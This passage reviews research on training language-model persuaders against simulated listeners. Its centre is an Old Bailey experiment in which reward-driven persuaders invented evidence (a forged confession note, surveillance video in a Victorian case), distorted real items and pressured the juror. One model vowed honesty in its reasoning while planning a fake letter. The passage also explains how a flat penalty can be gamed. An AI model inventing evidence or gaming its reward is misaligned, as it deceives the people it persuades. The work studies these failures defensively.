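The two features of a reply that matter most to people, its length and its links, affect models in the same way. But people were more likely to change their minds when a reply used words that weren't in their post, while models favored replies that stayed close to the post. A persuader trained on these models might learn to repeat its listener's words, which would make it less persuasive to people.

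The difference between people and models is modest. If the features are on a standard scale, as they are in the study's appendix, one standard deviation more new vocabulary in a reply would raise a 50% chance of success to about 53% with people and lower it to about 48% with models. The difference also depends on the measure used. In a larger analysis with 40 features, including several other measures of shared vocabulary, the overlap in content words had no clear effect on either people or models. The related measures may have split the effect between them, but the result needs confirmation.

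The estimates for formatting are almost identical for people and models. Only the models' estimate reached statistical significance, probably because there were eight times as many judgments from models as from people. The paper's abstract lists formatting among the things that models favour, but its introduction says that models are insensitive to it.

The original post also affected models more than people. A longer post made both harder to persuade, but the effect on models was over three times as strong. Models were also easier to persuade when the post often used "I" and "my", which made no difference with people. A longer description of the opinion in a persona could therefore make the model harder to persuade, even if the opinion itself was the same.

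### Emotion and authority on the forum

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 label each reply for the same three kinds of appeal. They conclude that models give too little weight to emotion and too much to credibility.

The evidence on emotion is thin. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of posters but only 24% of models. However, there were only about 60 such replies, or 1% of the data, so the true rate for people could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 54%. Most replies that appealed to emotion also used other appeals, which makes the effect of emotion hard to isolate.

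Replies that combined all three appeals were more common, at 15% of the total, and persuaded 57% of posters and 66% of models. Models also accepted more of the replies that combined authority with emotion (49% against posters' 43%), but that group was small too. The few replies that relied on authority alone did about equally badly with both audiences. Models therefore seem to overrate authority when other appeals accompany it, though replies with all three appeals may also persuade them for a different reason.

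On the forum, adding authority to other appeals was associated with more success among people, but in Moore and colleagues' conversations it was associated with less. Different definitions may explain part of this. Chen and colleagues count references to authoritative sources, while Moore and colleagues' instructions exclude most mentions of other people's expertise and focus on the speaker's own. The speakers also differ, since a forum user who describes years of work as a nurse may be telling the truth, but GPT-5 has no such experience. Replies with several appeals may also contain more argument. Moore and colleagues' result therefore doesn't justify building a persuadee that always distrusts authority.

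### Asking the model as an observer

Chen and colleagues' models showed extra resistance as outside observers. If that resistance lowered every reply's chances equally, it would matter little for training, because the arguments would still rank in the same order.

The broad strategies ranked in largely the same order when the models were observers as when they played the poster. Replies with all three appeals remained the most successful, and replies with emotion alone the least. But success rates fell by 24 to 26 percentage points for strategies that included logic and by only 14 to 20 points for the others, even where the strategies had started out about equally successful. For example, logical replies convinced an average of 50% of the models that played the poster, and replies that combined emotion and authority convinced 49%. The drops imply that emotion and authority together would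 have been more successful than logic among observers.

Individual judgments could change much more when the prompt addressed the model as an observer instead of the poster. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave the same answer in both roles for only 41% of replies, compared with 90% for GLM-4.7. A persuader trained on Gemini's judgments could get opposite rewards for the same argument, depending on the role in the prompt.

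When the models were observers, most of the features that had affected them differently from people had a more human-like effect. For example, the excessive influence of a long original post became much weaker. However, "I" and "my" in the post influenced models even more than before, and the effect of a reply's length moved further from its effect on people.

### Individual reactions and average effects

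Pohl and colleagues had their participants directly rank the comments on each topic from most to least convincing, and had models do the same while playing each participant. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average correlations ranged from −0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.02 for Claude Opus 4.6, about what random ordering would give.

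This result is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because people also disagreed with one another. The comment one participant found most convincing was often another's least convincing, so the comments' average ranks were close together. If people had no shared preferences, even a perfect model of the average person would have scored zero. The models, however, consistently ranked the same comments highly whichever participant they were simulating. A persuader trained on them would therefore get a consistent signal about which comments work, but people's rankings don't support that signal.

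The rankings also measure what people and models rank as convincing, which may not be what shifts their opinions. Pohl and colleagues leave open whether the comments that a model ranks highest would shift its opinion most.

More detailed personas may not solve the problem. Pohl and colleagues found that agreeableness predicted how far Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B changed their opinions, but no personality trait noticeably predicted how far people changed theirs. A persuader might therefore learn to adapt its arguments to traits that matter only in the simulation. But the study looked at many traits and several models, so one or two of these associations could be due to chance.

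Models do much better at predicting average effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports the test on 70 experiments that Anthis and colleagues cite. GPT-4's predictions of 476 effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

Uniform exaggeration affects neither a correlation nor GRPO, so this is the right kind of evidence. Averaging over many people also cancels out their personal reactions, which avoids the problem of individual disagreement. If the result also held for arguments within a single debate, simulated persuadees could be far better for training than the studies of individual reactions suggest.

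There is reason to doubt that GPT-4's ability to predict the results of Hewitt and colleagues' experiments extends to ranking similar messages about the same claim. The 476 effects come from experiments on different subjects, so a model could achieve a high overall correlation by recognising which experiments had large effects, without being able to rank the messages within each one. A persuader in training makes several attempts at the same claim with the same listener, and these may differ only in the choice of an example or the tone of a sentence.

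## What persuaders learn to do for the reward

A persuader rewarded only for opinion shift learns whatever tactics work on its simulated persuadee. The dishonest tactics are usually hard to count, because someone has to check the persuader's claims against the outside world. In an argument about the minimum wage, for example, the persuader can cite any fact, and each one would need checking. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by using criminal trials in which the prosecutor has a fixed list of evidence, so any witness or document not on the list is invented.

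### A prosecutor with a list of evidence

The trials took place at the Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Wei and colleagues trained persuaders on 1,121 cases and kept another 100 for testing. The persuader reads a summary of the case and all the evidence, including items that help the defendant, and then makes three arguments of about 500 words each. After each argument, the simulated juror estimates the probability of guilt and explains the estimate. The persuader sees both before making its next argument.

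The persuaders were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and the juror was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a larger model from the same developer. Training ran for 100 steps of GRPO with an outcome-only reward, which pays for opinion shift and ignores how the persuader achieved it, apart from formatting:

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial probability of guilt, $\mu_3$ is its probability after the third argument, and $r_f$ is a score for correct formatting.

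Wei and colleagues tell the persuader to reveal the evidence that most increases the chance of conviction, but also to "be honest about what you present". They tell it that a wrongful conviction counts against the prosecution, yet neither honesty nor the defendant's actual guilt affects the reward.

The juror never sees the list of evidence. The researchers warn it that the prosecutor wants a conviction and may leave things out, but also assure it that any evidence the prosecutor reveals "is always true". A juror that believes an invented document is therefore following its instructions. The experiment tests how a persuader behaves when its listener cannot catch it in a lie, but we can learn little from it about how gullible the juror would be without those instructions. People are often in a similar position when a stranger cites a study, although nobody has promised them that the stranger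 is truthful.

### From one invention to six

Training made the persuaders far more effective. With the stubborn juror, whose belief in guilt starts at 0.1, Qwen3-4B achieved an average shift of 0.49 before training and Qwen3-8B one of 0.37. Training raised both to 0.86. The largest possible shift is 0.9, so the juror finished close to certain that nearly every defendant was guilty, with an average belief of 0.96. Under the averaging rule of Bayesian persuasion, a rational juror whose starting belief of 0.1 was correct would still average 0.1 at the end.

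Over the same 100 steps, the persuaders' inventions increased from about one per game to more than six, or roughly one for every 250 words of argument.

To follow other tactics, Wei and colleagues had a language model check each game for 42 persuasion strategies. They class 31 of these as aligned, such as logical appeals and expert endorsements, and 11 as misaligned. Four misaligned strategies distort the facts, and the other seven are coercive, such as threats. Three misaligned strategies grew the most:

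- False information, which in the trials means inventing evidence.
- Misrepresentation, which means distorting an item that is on the list.
- Belief coercion, which means telling the juror what probability or verdict to reach.

The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%. This is much smaller than the increase in inventions because each strategy counts only once per game, even if the persuader repeats it.

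Persuaders trained with the stubborn juror became more dishonest than those trained with the neutral one, which starts at 0.5. By the end of training, Qwen3-4B invented evidence in 73% of games with the neutral juror and in nearly all games with the stubborn one. This may be because the researchers instructed the stubborn juror to require "overwhelming, decisive, corroborated evidence", which the record of an old trial often lacks but a persuader can always make up. The stubborn juror also leaves more room for a shift, but that probably isn't the reason, since GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes most differences of scale.

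This happened in the trial of George Ackerman and David Gutteridge for stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. A constable had seen Gutteridge unlock a back room and then found the clothes under the bed. After training, Qwen3-4B used this evidence in its first argument and raised the juror's probability of guilt from 0.1 to 0.45. It also wrote that only Gutteridge could get into the room, although the key was on the outside. The juror's explanation was that the case still lacked an eyewitness to the theft or a confession.

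After the juror described the evidence that would persuade it, the persuader supplied that evidence in its second argument. It produced a note in Gutteridge's handwriting that read "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also added surveillance video from a public house, which no trial held before 1914 could have had.

Qwen3-8B invented evidence even when doing so could barely raise its reward. The juror was already 92% sure that Thomas Stone had forged two bills of exchange, so the last argument could add at most 0.08. The persuader still introduced a forensic document examiner, bank records and a recorded confession, and numbered them as if they were on the list of evidence. GRPO's credit assignment may encourage this, because it makes every part of a winning conversation more likely, including lies that contributed nothing.

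Wei and colleagues then tested the persuaders on two tasks they hadn't been trained on. In one, a seller who knows the truth about a house's features, such as whether it has a garage or basement, tries to get a buyer to view it. In the other, a nutritionist who knows facts such as that exercise helps and herbal tea doesn't advises a patient who wants more energy. After their courtroom training, the persuaders made things up substantially more in both tasks, and Qwen3-8B's inventions more than doubled. So they seem to have learned a general habit of making things up, rather than one specific to trials. However, the nutrition task is a weak test because all 28 of its games use the same five facts.

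### Honest tactics that also paid

Honest strategies worked on the juror too. To find out what the juror responded to, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B played on the test cases. The prompts either left the choice of strategy open, restricted the persuader to one strategy, or listed which strategies it could and couldn't use.

A simple comparison of strategies would mislead, since some cases have stronger evidence and some prompts lead to better arguments. The researchers therefore calculated how far each game's result was from what its case and prompt would predict:

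$$\tilde{y}_i = y_i - \alpha_{c(i)} - \beta_{g(i)}$$

Here $y_i$ is the juror's final probability of guilt in game $i$, $\alpha$ is the effect of the prompt and persuader model, and $\beta$ is the effect of the case. If games with a certain prompt and model average 0.60, and a case adds 0.15, a final probability of 0.80 leaves 0.05 unexplained. They adjusted the use of each strategy in the same way and measured its correlation with the unexplained part of the final probability.

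Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations with the juror's final belief. But logical appeals and anchoring (giving the listener an early reference point to judge by) also correlated positively. The reward depends only on the outcome, so it gives a persuader no reason to prefer these honest strategies. Training reinforces whichever successful tactic the persuader finds first, and a small model may find it easier to write a fake confession than a careful argument from weak evidence.

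The correlations don't prove that a strategy caused the shift. A persuader that misrepresents one item may also be more forceful in other ways, and the analysis doesn't adjust for other strategies used in the same game. The single-strategy prompts could have given better evidence, because the researchers assigned the strategy in each one. But the adjustment subtracts average differences between prompts, so it may have removed that evidence.

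### Lying or failing to notice

Wei and colleagues call an invented claim deception if the persuader knows that the evidence doesn't support it, and hallucination if the persuader fails to notice. To tell these apart, they collected 100 invented claims from each persuader at each of three stages: before training, at step 50 and at step 100. They then asked the version of the persuader from each stage whether the claims were true.

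They asked the model in two ways. In the first, they asked it directly, outside the game, and gave it the case and its evidence. In the second, they put it back in the prosecutor's role, just before the argument that contained the invention, and the judge interrupted with a question that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully for the court record.

Given the same set of inventions, the models accepted more of them as true later in training, and also when they were in the prosecutor's role. Inventions from later in training were easier to recognise, perhaps because they had become more blatant. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models make some inventions without noticing, rather than to deceive deliberately.

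The courtroom version of the question can't establish this, because a prosecutor that was knowingly lying would also answer "true". The direct question is better evidence, since there is no juror to persuade. But every claim in the test was false, so if training had only made the model more likely to answer "true" to any claim, it would still appear to have become worse at recognising inventions. Including true claims in the test would have shown whether this happened.

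A later experiment suggests that failing to notice false evidence isn't the main problem. The researchers added a second exercise to persuasion training, in which the persuader had to tell real evidence from false. The examples included invented evidence, real evidence, real evidence with one detail changed, and reworded real evidence. The altered and reworded items kept the persuader from relying on length, since the inventions averaged about ten words and the real items about 33.

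After the exercise, the persuaders were nearly perfect at recognising invented evidence, but they used almost as many misaligned strategies as persuaders that hadn't done it. If they had been inventing evidence mainly by mistake, the exercise should have helped much more. A model may be able to judge a claim when asked about it and still not apply that skill while writing, but the reward for inventing evidence had not changed.

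### Forbidding misaligned strategies

The simplest remedy is to forbid the bad tactics. Wei and colleagues wrote a longer prompt that defines all 42 strategies and prohibits the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this prompt reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game with the stubborn juror by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B.

They also fine-tuned the persuaders on 614 games in which the auditing model had found no misaligned strategy. When the examples came from the same model as the persuader, the reduction grew to 19.2% for Qwen3-4B and 27.2% for Qwen3-8B. With examples from GPT-5.4-mini, a more capable model, the reduction was 45.1% for Qwen3-4B and 16.4% for Qwen3-8B.

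The persuaders quickly went back to misaligned strategies once training with the outcome-only reward began, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini remained somewhat better than the others.

Prohibiting a strategy can achieve little, as the trial of Samuel Harvey shows. Harvey was accused of assaulting an attorney, James Tawney, in 1849. Before one argument, Qwen3-4B listed the forbidden strategies in its private reasoning and wrote that it would make no false claims. In the same passage, it planned to introduce a letter from Tawney's secretary that is not in the evidence.

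In the resulting argument, the persuader dated the letter 1 November and called this a week before the assault, when it was two days before. It presented the letter as Harvey's threat against Tawney, but the words it made up are a warning to Harvey. It also claimed that someone had checked the letter against the original estate records. The model could evidently repeat the rule against false claims without applying it to its own argument.

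### A penalty for each strategy

Wei and colleagues then changed the reward. The auditing model gave each misaligned strategy a label, $x_k$, of 1 if it appeared anywhere in the game and 0 if it didn't. Each strategy that appeared cost 0.3:

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f - 0.3\sum_k x_k$$

The table applies this formula to four attempts at the same case, with invented shifts and the formatting score left out.

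| Attempt | Shift | Strategies penalised | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real evidence only | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| One invented letter | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 |
| One invented letter and a threat | 0.7 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Six invented documents | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |

The honest attempt earns more reward than the attempt that combines two misaligned strategies, but less than the one that only invents a letter. A misaligned strategy raises the reward whenever it adds more than 0.3 to the shift. This is easily possible with the stubborn juror, whose belief can rise by 0.9. The same 0.3 penalty would be a stronger deterrent with the neutral juror, because even complete certainty of guilt would be a shift of only 0.5.

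The attempt with six invented documents gets the highest reward. The first invention incurs a penalty of 0.3 and the other five add nothing to it, because the label records only whether the persuader invented anything. The penalty therefore encourages a persuader to give up minor offences and make full use of the one that raises its reward most.

GRPO can weaken the penalty further. If every attempt in a group contains an invented claim, each loses 0.3, and subtracting the group's average cancels the loss. The persuader then learns which inventions work best. The auditing model already lists the invented claims individually, so penalizing each one would be a straightforward change. An attempt with one invention would then score higher than an equally persuasive attempt with six.

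Even this blunt penalty had a large effect. The table shows results after 200 steps, all with the longer prompt and the stubborn juror.

| Persuader | Misaligned strategies per game | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no examples | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, no examples | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.4-mini's examples | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.4-mini's examples | −60.5% | +48.5% |

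But this made the persuaders less persuasive. The outcome-only reward had raised the belief shift by 76% for Qwen3-4B and 132% for Qwen3-8B, though with a different prompt and half as many steps. Still, the persuaders with GPT-5.4-mini's examples had a balance of persuasiveness and misalignment comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini itself and GPT-5.5.

A persuader's honesty before reinforcement learning poorly predicted the final result. Qwen3-8B initially improved more with its own examples than with GPT-5.4-mini's, but after training with the penalty, its own examples gave it little advantage over having none. Perhaps a model's own clean games come mostly from cases with strong evidence, while GPT-5.4-mini's also show how to argue a weaker case honestly.

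Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, and distortion was harder to remove. This may be partly because the penalty for inventions was flat. A persuader can also stop writing "the probability of guilt is over 90%" without weakening its argument much, whereas an invented confession may be what wins the case.

With the penalty, the longer prompt and GPT-5.4-mini's examples, Qwen3-4B argued the Ackerman case using the constable's discovery and the two men's denials instead of the note and the video. After two arguments, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.82, so honest persuasion could evidently be effective in this case. But the persuader didn't mention testimony from Ackerman's wife that she had put the bag on her own bed, which complicates the story of a theft. Leaving out inconvenient evidence isn't one of the 11 misaligned strategies. It may be acceptable for a prosecutor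 who faces a defence lawyer, but a persuader that gives health advice could do harm by doing it.

### How far to trust the count

The results depend on where Wei and colleagues drew the line between aligned and misaligned strategies. Their aligned list includes appeals to fear and guilt, deadlines that press the listener to decide, and attempts to create a sense of shortage. A persuader could use all of these without being penalized. Their misaligned list includes belief coercion, which covers telling the juror what verdict it should reach. Human prosecutors do this routinely, so some of the increase in misaligned strategies may be ordinary courtroom language.

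They also depend on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which served as both juror and auditor. As auditor it sees the list of evidence, so it can catch inventions that it had to accept as juror. But it may miss the same flaws in both roles, and training with the penalty rewards the persuader for arguments that the model wrongly judges to be both convincing and clean.

To check the auditor, the researchers asked doctoral students in natural language processing to review its verdicts on 30 games. The students agreed with 95% of the verdicts (a kappa of 0.81). However, none of the games came from persuaders trained with the outcome-only reward, so the check doesn't cover the games with more than six inventions. The students may also have been more inclined to agree because they were reviewing the auditor's verdicts instead of judging the games from scratch.

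The auditor doesn't always seem to follow its instructions, so the exact count of inventions is uncertain. It was told to exclude statements about what is missing from the evidence, such as "no witness saw", yet the researchers' example of an invention in the Hammersmith ghost case is that no one had reported seeing a ghost that night. The increase itself is harder to doubt, because the auditor was also told to leave out doubtful claims, and some inventions were obvious, such as a surveillance video in a Victorian case.

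Wei and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with other models. A larger persuader, Qwen3-14B, showed a similar pattern. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced the original juror in testing, the remedies compared with one another much as before. The tactics therefore don't seem to depend on a quirk of one juror, but they could still depend on something language models have in common.

Only a test with people could show which strategies work just on simulated jurors, and the researchers didn't run one. Telling the juror that the probability of guilt is now 98% might work only on a model whose instructions emphasize priors and Bayes' rule, while a forged confession would probably convince many people too. The study counts both as misaligned strategies without distinguishing between them. In other studies, persuaders tested on people have also tended to become less accurate as they became more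 persuasive, so invented facts are probably not just a way of exploiting simulated listeners.

### Concession, rebuttal and repetition

The ToMAP persuader that Han and colleagues trained seems to have learned to argue more politely. They used GPT-4o to label its arguments for nine tactics and compared them with the untrained model's. The trained persuader more often looked for common ground, conceded a point, or answered an objection before the listener raised it. It relied less on rhetoric, social appeals and authority, and cited evidence slightly more often.

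Han and colleagues describe this style as more logical and more aware of the listener. Part of the style may come from the information ToMAP adds to the prompt. A persuader that receives three likely objections before it writes is bound to answer more objections in advance, whatever the reward. Applying the same labels to the persuader trained without those additions would show how much of the change came from reinforcement learning alone.

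This result also doesn't contradict the Old Bailey result, because the nine tactics describe how a persuader argues, not whether its facts are true. A persuader can concede a point and then cite a study that doesn't exist. ToMAP's debates have no list of evidence to check against, so the small increase in cited evidence could come from sound evidence or invented evidence.

The persuader trained without ToMAP's additions repeated itself more and more in the later stages of training, despite a small penalty for repetition. Both versions that received the likely objections kept their arguments varied.

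Han and colleagues credit this variety with making ToMAP's arguments more effective, but their results complicate that explanation. The version that received objections without the listener's attitudes also avoided repetition, yet it shifted the listener less than the repetitive persuader did. So repetition can't have hurt much in three-message conversations. It may even have helped, since a naive persuader that only repeats the claim did well with ordinary simulated persuadees in Moore and colleagues' tests. Repetition did hurt in ten-message conversations, where the repetitive persuader stopped making progress after the first few messages.

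Researchers can instruct simulated listeners to resist repetition. Liu and colleagues tell theirs to become permanently resistant to a strategy once the persuader has used it more than twice without progress. This gives the persuader a reason to vary its approach, but not to tell the truth. A listener that can't check facts may penalize a repeated argument and still reward a new lie in every message.

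Rewarding a persuader for shifting opinions may also train it to talk listeners out of true beliefs, because the reward is as large for creating an error as for correcting one. Bozdag and colleagues study this danger in *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (2026). Tan and colleagues got small models to give up most of their correct answers even without a trained persuader.

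## Making simulated persuadees behave more like people

An ordinary prompt describes the listener but leaves the size of any opinion shift up to the language model. Moore and colleagues used a network of beliefs to determine the shift instead. A simpler method keeps the language model but gives it a formula for updating the listener's opinion.

### Prescribing how beliefs change

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, put such formulas in the prompts of models that played the court in Old Bailey cases. (Cheng also co-wrote the earlier study with You.) One formula is a rule that David Grether published in 1980 to describe how people depart from Bayes' rule:

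$$\text{posterior odds} = (\text{prior odds})^{\alpha} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{\beta}$$

The odds are the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty than if they were innocent. If both exponents are 1, this is Bayes' rule.

Suppose the court starts with a 0.20 probability of guilt, or odds of 0.25, and hears evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.

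| Listener | α | β | Posterior odds | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Underreacts to evidence | 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Overreacts to evidence | 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| Neglects its starting belief | 0.5 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.60 |

Cheng and colleagues also tested affine distortion, in which the listener moves only part of the way from its starting belief to the Bayesian answer. Moving halfway would give 0.31 in this example. In motivated updating, that fraction depends on the evidence, so the listener can discount evidence that conflicts with its beliefs. In explanation-based updating, pieces of evidence count for more when they fit together into a causal story.

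A program revealed the evidence in three rounds, starting with either the most or the least damaging items. The larger models mostly changed their verdicts in the expected direction. With the most damaging evidence first, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases after one round under Bayes' rule, but in only 26% when told to move halfway. With the least damaging evidence first, DeepSeek-V3.1 convicted in 12% of cases under Bayes' rule and 41% with β at 2. Llama-3.1-8B was inconsistent, and GPT-OSS-120B convicted slightly more often under the halfway rule, which should have made it more cautious.

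These verdicts don't show that the models did the arithmetic. The cases start from a 0.5 probability of guilt, so moving only halfway towards a belief of 0.9 gives 0.7, and any belief that would have ended above 0.5 still does. A court that convicts whenever guilt is more likely than innocence would therefore give the same verdict under both rules. Either GPT-5 required more certainty than that, or it treated the formula as general advice to be careful.

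### Whether the order of the evidence matters

Under Bayes' rule, the same evidence should lead to the same belief in any order. After the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases when the most damaging items came first and in 22% when the least damaging came first. The two courts had seen different evidence by then, so they can be compared fairly only in the third round, when both have seen everything.

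Cheng and colleagues conclude that the order of evidence matters, even for models told to follow Bayes' rule. They liken this to the way people discount evidence that contradicts an early impression. As support, they cite a sharp fall in convictions when weak evidence follows strong evidence. But a listener that discounted the later evidence would hardly change its verdict, and a Bayesian might also become less certain of guilt as evidence for the defence came in.

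If simulated persuadees give early evidence too much weight, a persuader trained on them will learn to open with its best point. This will help it persuade people only to the extent that they share that bias.

### Training small models to follow the rules

Smaller models needed more than a prompt, so Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning. Each rule gives an exact answer, $\mu^*$, when the pieces of evidence are independent. The reward for a reported belief $\mu$ can therefore be

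$$r = 1 - |\mu - \mu^*|$$

They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a mixture of rules and tested them with rule parameters outside the training range. The average error fell by 26.5%, to between 0.17 and 0.23 depending on the model. These errors are still larger than the 0.13 gap between the Bayesian listener and the underreacting one in the example above, so a trained model could easily fail to distinguish the two.

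Mistral-7B got worse at motivated updating, with its error rising from 0.16 to 0.24. Training only on Grether's rule made all three models worse at motivated updating but better at Bayes' rule. A developer who wants to simulate several kinds of listener probably has to train each kind.

### Comparing the rules with real verdicts

For each of 446 court sessions, Cheng and colleagues estimated the values of α, β and the conviction threshold that best fitted the recorded verdicts. For ten of these sessions, they gave models either the values or a persona that described the same biases in words. GPT-5.4 matched 78% of the real verdicts with the numbers and 74% with the persona, while Claude Sonnet 4 matched 80% and 71%. The two Llama models did slightly worse with the numbers than with the persona.

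The comparison gives the numbers an advantage. They came from the verdicts of the same sessions, and Cheng and colleagues don't mention setting any cases aside for testing. The personas conveyed only whether each exponent was above or below 1. The same language model rated the strength of the evidence and recorded the verdict, so the verdict may have influenced its ratings.

A rule also leaves the hardest judgement to the model, which must decide how strong the evidence is before applying the formula. Bayes' rule doesn't protect a listener that mistakes a lie for strong evidence. In one test, GPT-OSS-120B played a con artist, and the listener had 100 dollars and instructions to follow Bayes' rule. The con artist cited a glowing new report from a charity watchdog. The listener called the report credible and chose to give 20 dollars, then 30 after hearing that a sponsor would match larger gifts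 twice over.

### When the listener becomes someone else

Even a good rule for changing opinions won't help if the simulated listener becomes a different person during the conversation. A persona such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves most traits open, and a language model fills them in from whatever it reads next. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two health coaches. The model may play a serious athlete for a coach who talks about exercise in technical terms, and someone less active for a coach who speaks more generally. If the second listener is more satisfied, the second coach may be better, or the model may just be playing someone easier to please.

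This persona drift can look like persuasion. Suppose that the simulated Republicans in a survey rate their agreement with stricter border enforcement at 0.8, the simulated Democrats rate theirs at 0.3, and no message changes either rating. If a persona that doesn't mention party answers as a Republican half the time, its average agreement is 0.55. If a message about border security makes it answer as a Republican 70% of the time, the average becomes

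$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.65$$

The measured opinion shift is 0.10, though nobody has changed their mind. Drift in the other direction would hide a real effect. A persuader in training could therefore earn rewards for messages that lead the model to simulate a sympathetic listener, but those messages would have no comparable effect on people, whose backgrounds are already fixed.

### Asking about things that cannot change

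Lin and colleagues detect drift with negative controls, which are questions whose answers the message shouldn't affect. They give the same persona one of two messages and then ask about its race or citizenship in a separate branch of the conversation. If the answers depend on the message, the model is playing different people.

They measure the difference with the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z |P_1(z) - P_0(z)|$$

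Here $P_1(z)$ and $P_0(z)$ are the shares of trials with answer $z$ after each message. If a persona says it is white in 60% of trials after one message and 40% after the other, and gives the same alternative in all other trials, the distance is 0.20. Even without drift, chance would produce an average distance of about 0.10 with two equally common answers and 30 trials per message, the number used in most of these experiments.

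Some of the controls, such as political ideology and views on other policies, are weaker than race because a persuasive message might really change them. Doudkin and colleagues' question about past plastic use is a stricter control, and their simulated participants failed it.

Lin and colleagues tested six models with leading statements about illegal immigration and in chats with a recommender that either praised or criticized a book or film. Drift was widespread. Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, drifted most in the immigration survey, but it and GPT-OSS-20B hardly drifted in the film chats. The researchers suggest that capable models drift more because they are better at inferring who would be having such a conversation, but this doesn't explain Gemma-3-4B's result in the survey.

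### Filling in the persona

The proposed correction is to describe the persona more fully in advance. Lin and colleagues ask the simulated person about further traits after each message, pick one set of answers at random and add it to the persona. They then start again, using the same fuller persona for both messages. They add two traits at a time, beginning with general ones such as region and income, then moving to questions related to the topic.

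In the immigration survey, drift eventually fell, but for several models it first rose as the researchers added traits such as education and marital status. Adding religion and the topic questions helped more. In the book and film chats, drift fell clearly for Gemma-4-31B but barely changed for GPT-OSS-20B. The messages' measured effects also changed over the first few rounds before settling, which suggests drift had distorted the original estimates.

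For persuasion training, this correction could remove too much. One of the added questions is whether the person believes the US borders are currently secure. A message about border security might persuade someone by honestly changing their answer. Fixing the answer in the persona would then suppress real persuasion along with the drift. Traits that people had before the conversation, such as religion or occupation, are safer additions.

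Lin and colleagues did not compare the simulated people with real ones. The model also invents the added traits, so a simulated person may be consistent but unlike anyone in the intended audience. Doudkin and colleagues at least avoid that problem by basing their simulations on real participants.

A fuller persona also gives the model more to keep track of. After the book chats, some models couldn't correctly repeat the traits in their own prompts. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Persuasion Simulations with Cultural and Speaker-Specific Information*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address this kind of problem by using the speaker's profile at every stage of writing the dialogue. They also match the language of the prompts to the speaker's native language. In simulations of speakers from eight countries, repeating the profile and cultural details made the speakers' positions more stable and their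 arguments more varied and informative.

A simulated persuadee's background should stay the same throughout the conversation, but its opinion has to be able to change in response to a good argument, so more stability isn't always better.

### Why stubbornness is no repair

A developer could also train a credulous persuadee to resist persuasion. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) showed that this can go badly if the model learns only to resist.

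The researchers had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. A reply scored a point for giving the right answer, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. They then used DPO to train models on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring replies. Some pairs taught a model to keep a right answer, and others taught it to give up a wrong one. The table shows how Llama-3.1-70B did on new questions after training on one type of pair or on a balanced mixture.

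| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training Llama-3.1-70B only to resist persuasion didn't help it keep right answers, perhaps because in some runs it learned to refuse to answer. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B kept right answers more often (55%, up from 27%) but accepted fewer corrections (19%, down from 59%). Tan and colleagues later found the same trade-off when they trained a model on examples of resistance.

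Making simulated persuadees stubborn is no better for training a persuader. At best, it shrinks every opinion shift by the same proportion, which makes no difference to GRPO. In Wei and colleagues' trials, the stubborn juror led persuaders to invent more evidence.

Balanced training avoids the worst of this, but it depends on knowing the right answer, and questions such as whether to raise the minimum wage have no answer key. The trained models also didn't learn to judge arguments. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy whether Llama-3.1-8B would change its answer, and the only features that clearly mattered were the probabilities the model assigned to the old and new answers. Whether the new answer was correct made no significant difference once they accounted for these probabilities. A persuader trained on such a listener could still succeed with a plausible falsehood.

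People sometimes reject good corrections and accept bad ones, so a simulated persuadee that reasons better may not imitate them better. To imitate them, it would have to make the same mistakes on the same arguments, and training on trivia answers isn't designed to teach that.

### Training on a mixed audience

People differ in how they respond to evidence, so Cheng and colleagues trained some persuaders on listeners that followed different rules. GPT-5-mini played every listener, with a prompt that specified one of the rules and its parameters. Other persuaders trained only on listeners told to follow Bayes' rule.

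The table shows the average opinion shift on two test audiences. One used a mixture of rules, and the other used Grether's rule with the values estimated from real court sessions. The listeners started at 0.5, so the largest possible shift was 0.5.

| Persuader | Training audience | Shift, mixed rules | Shift, court-based values |
|---|---|---|---|
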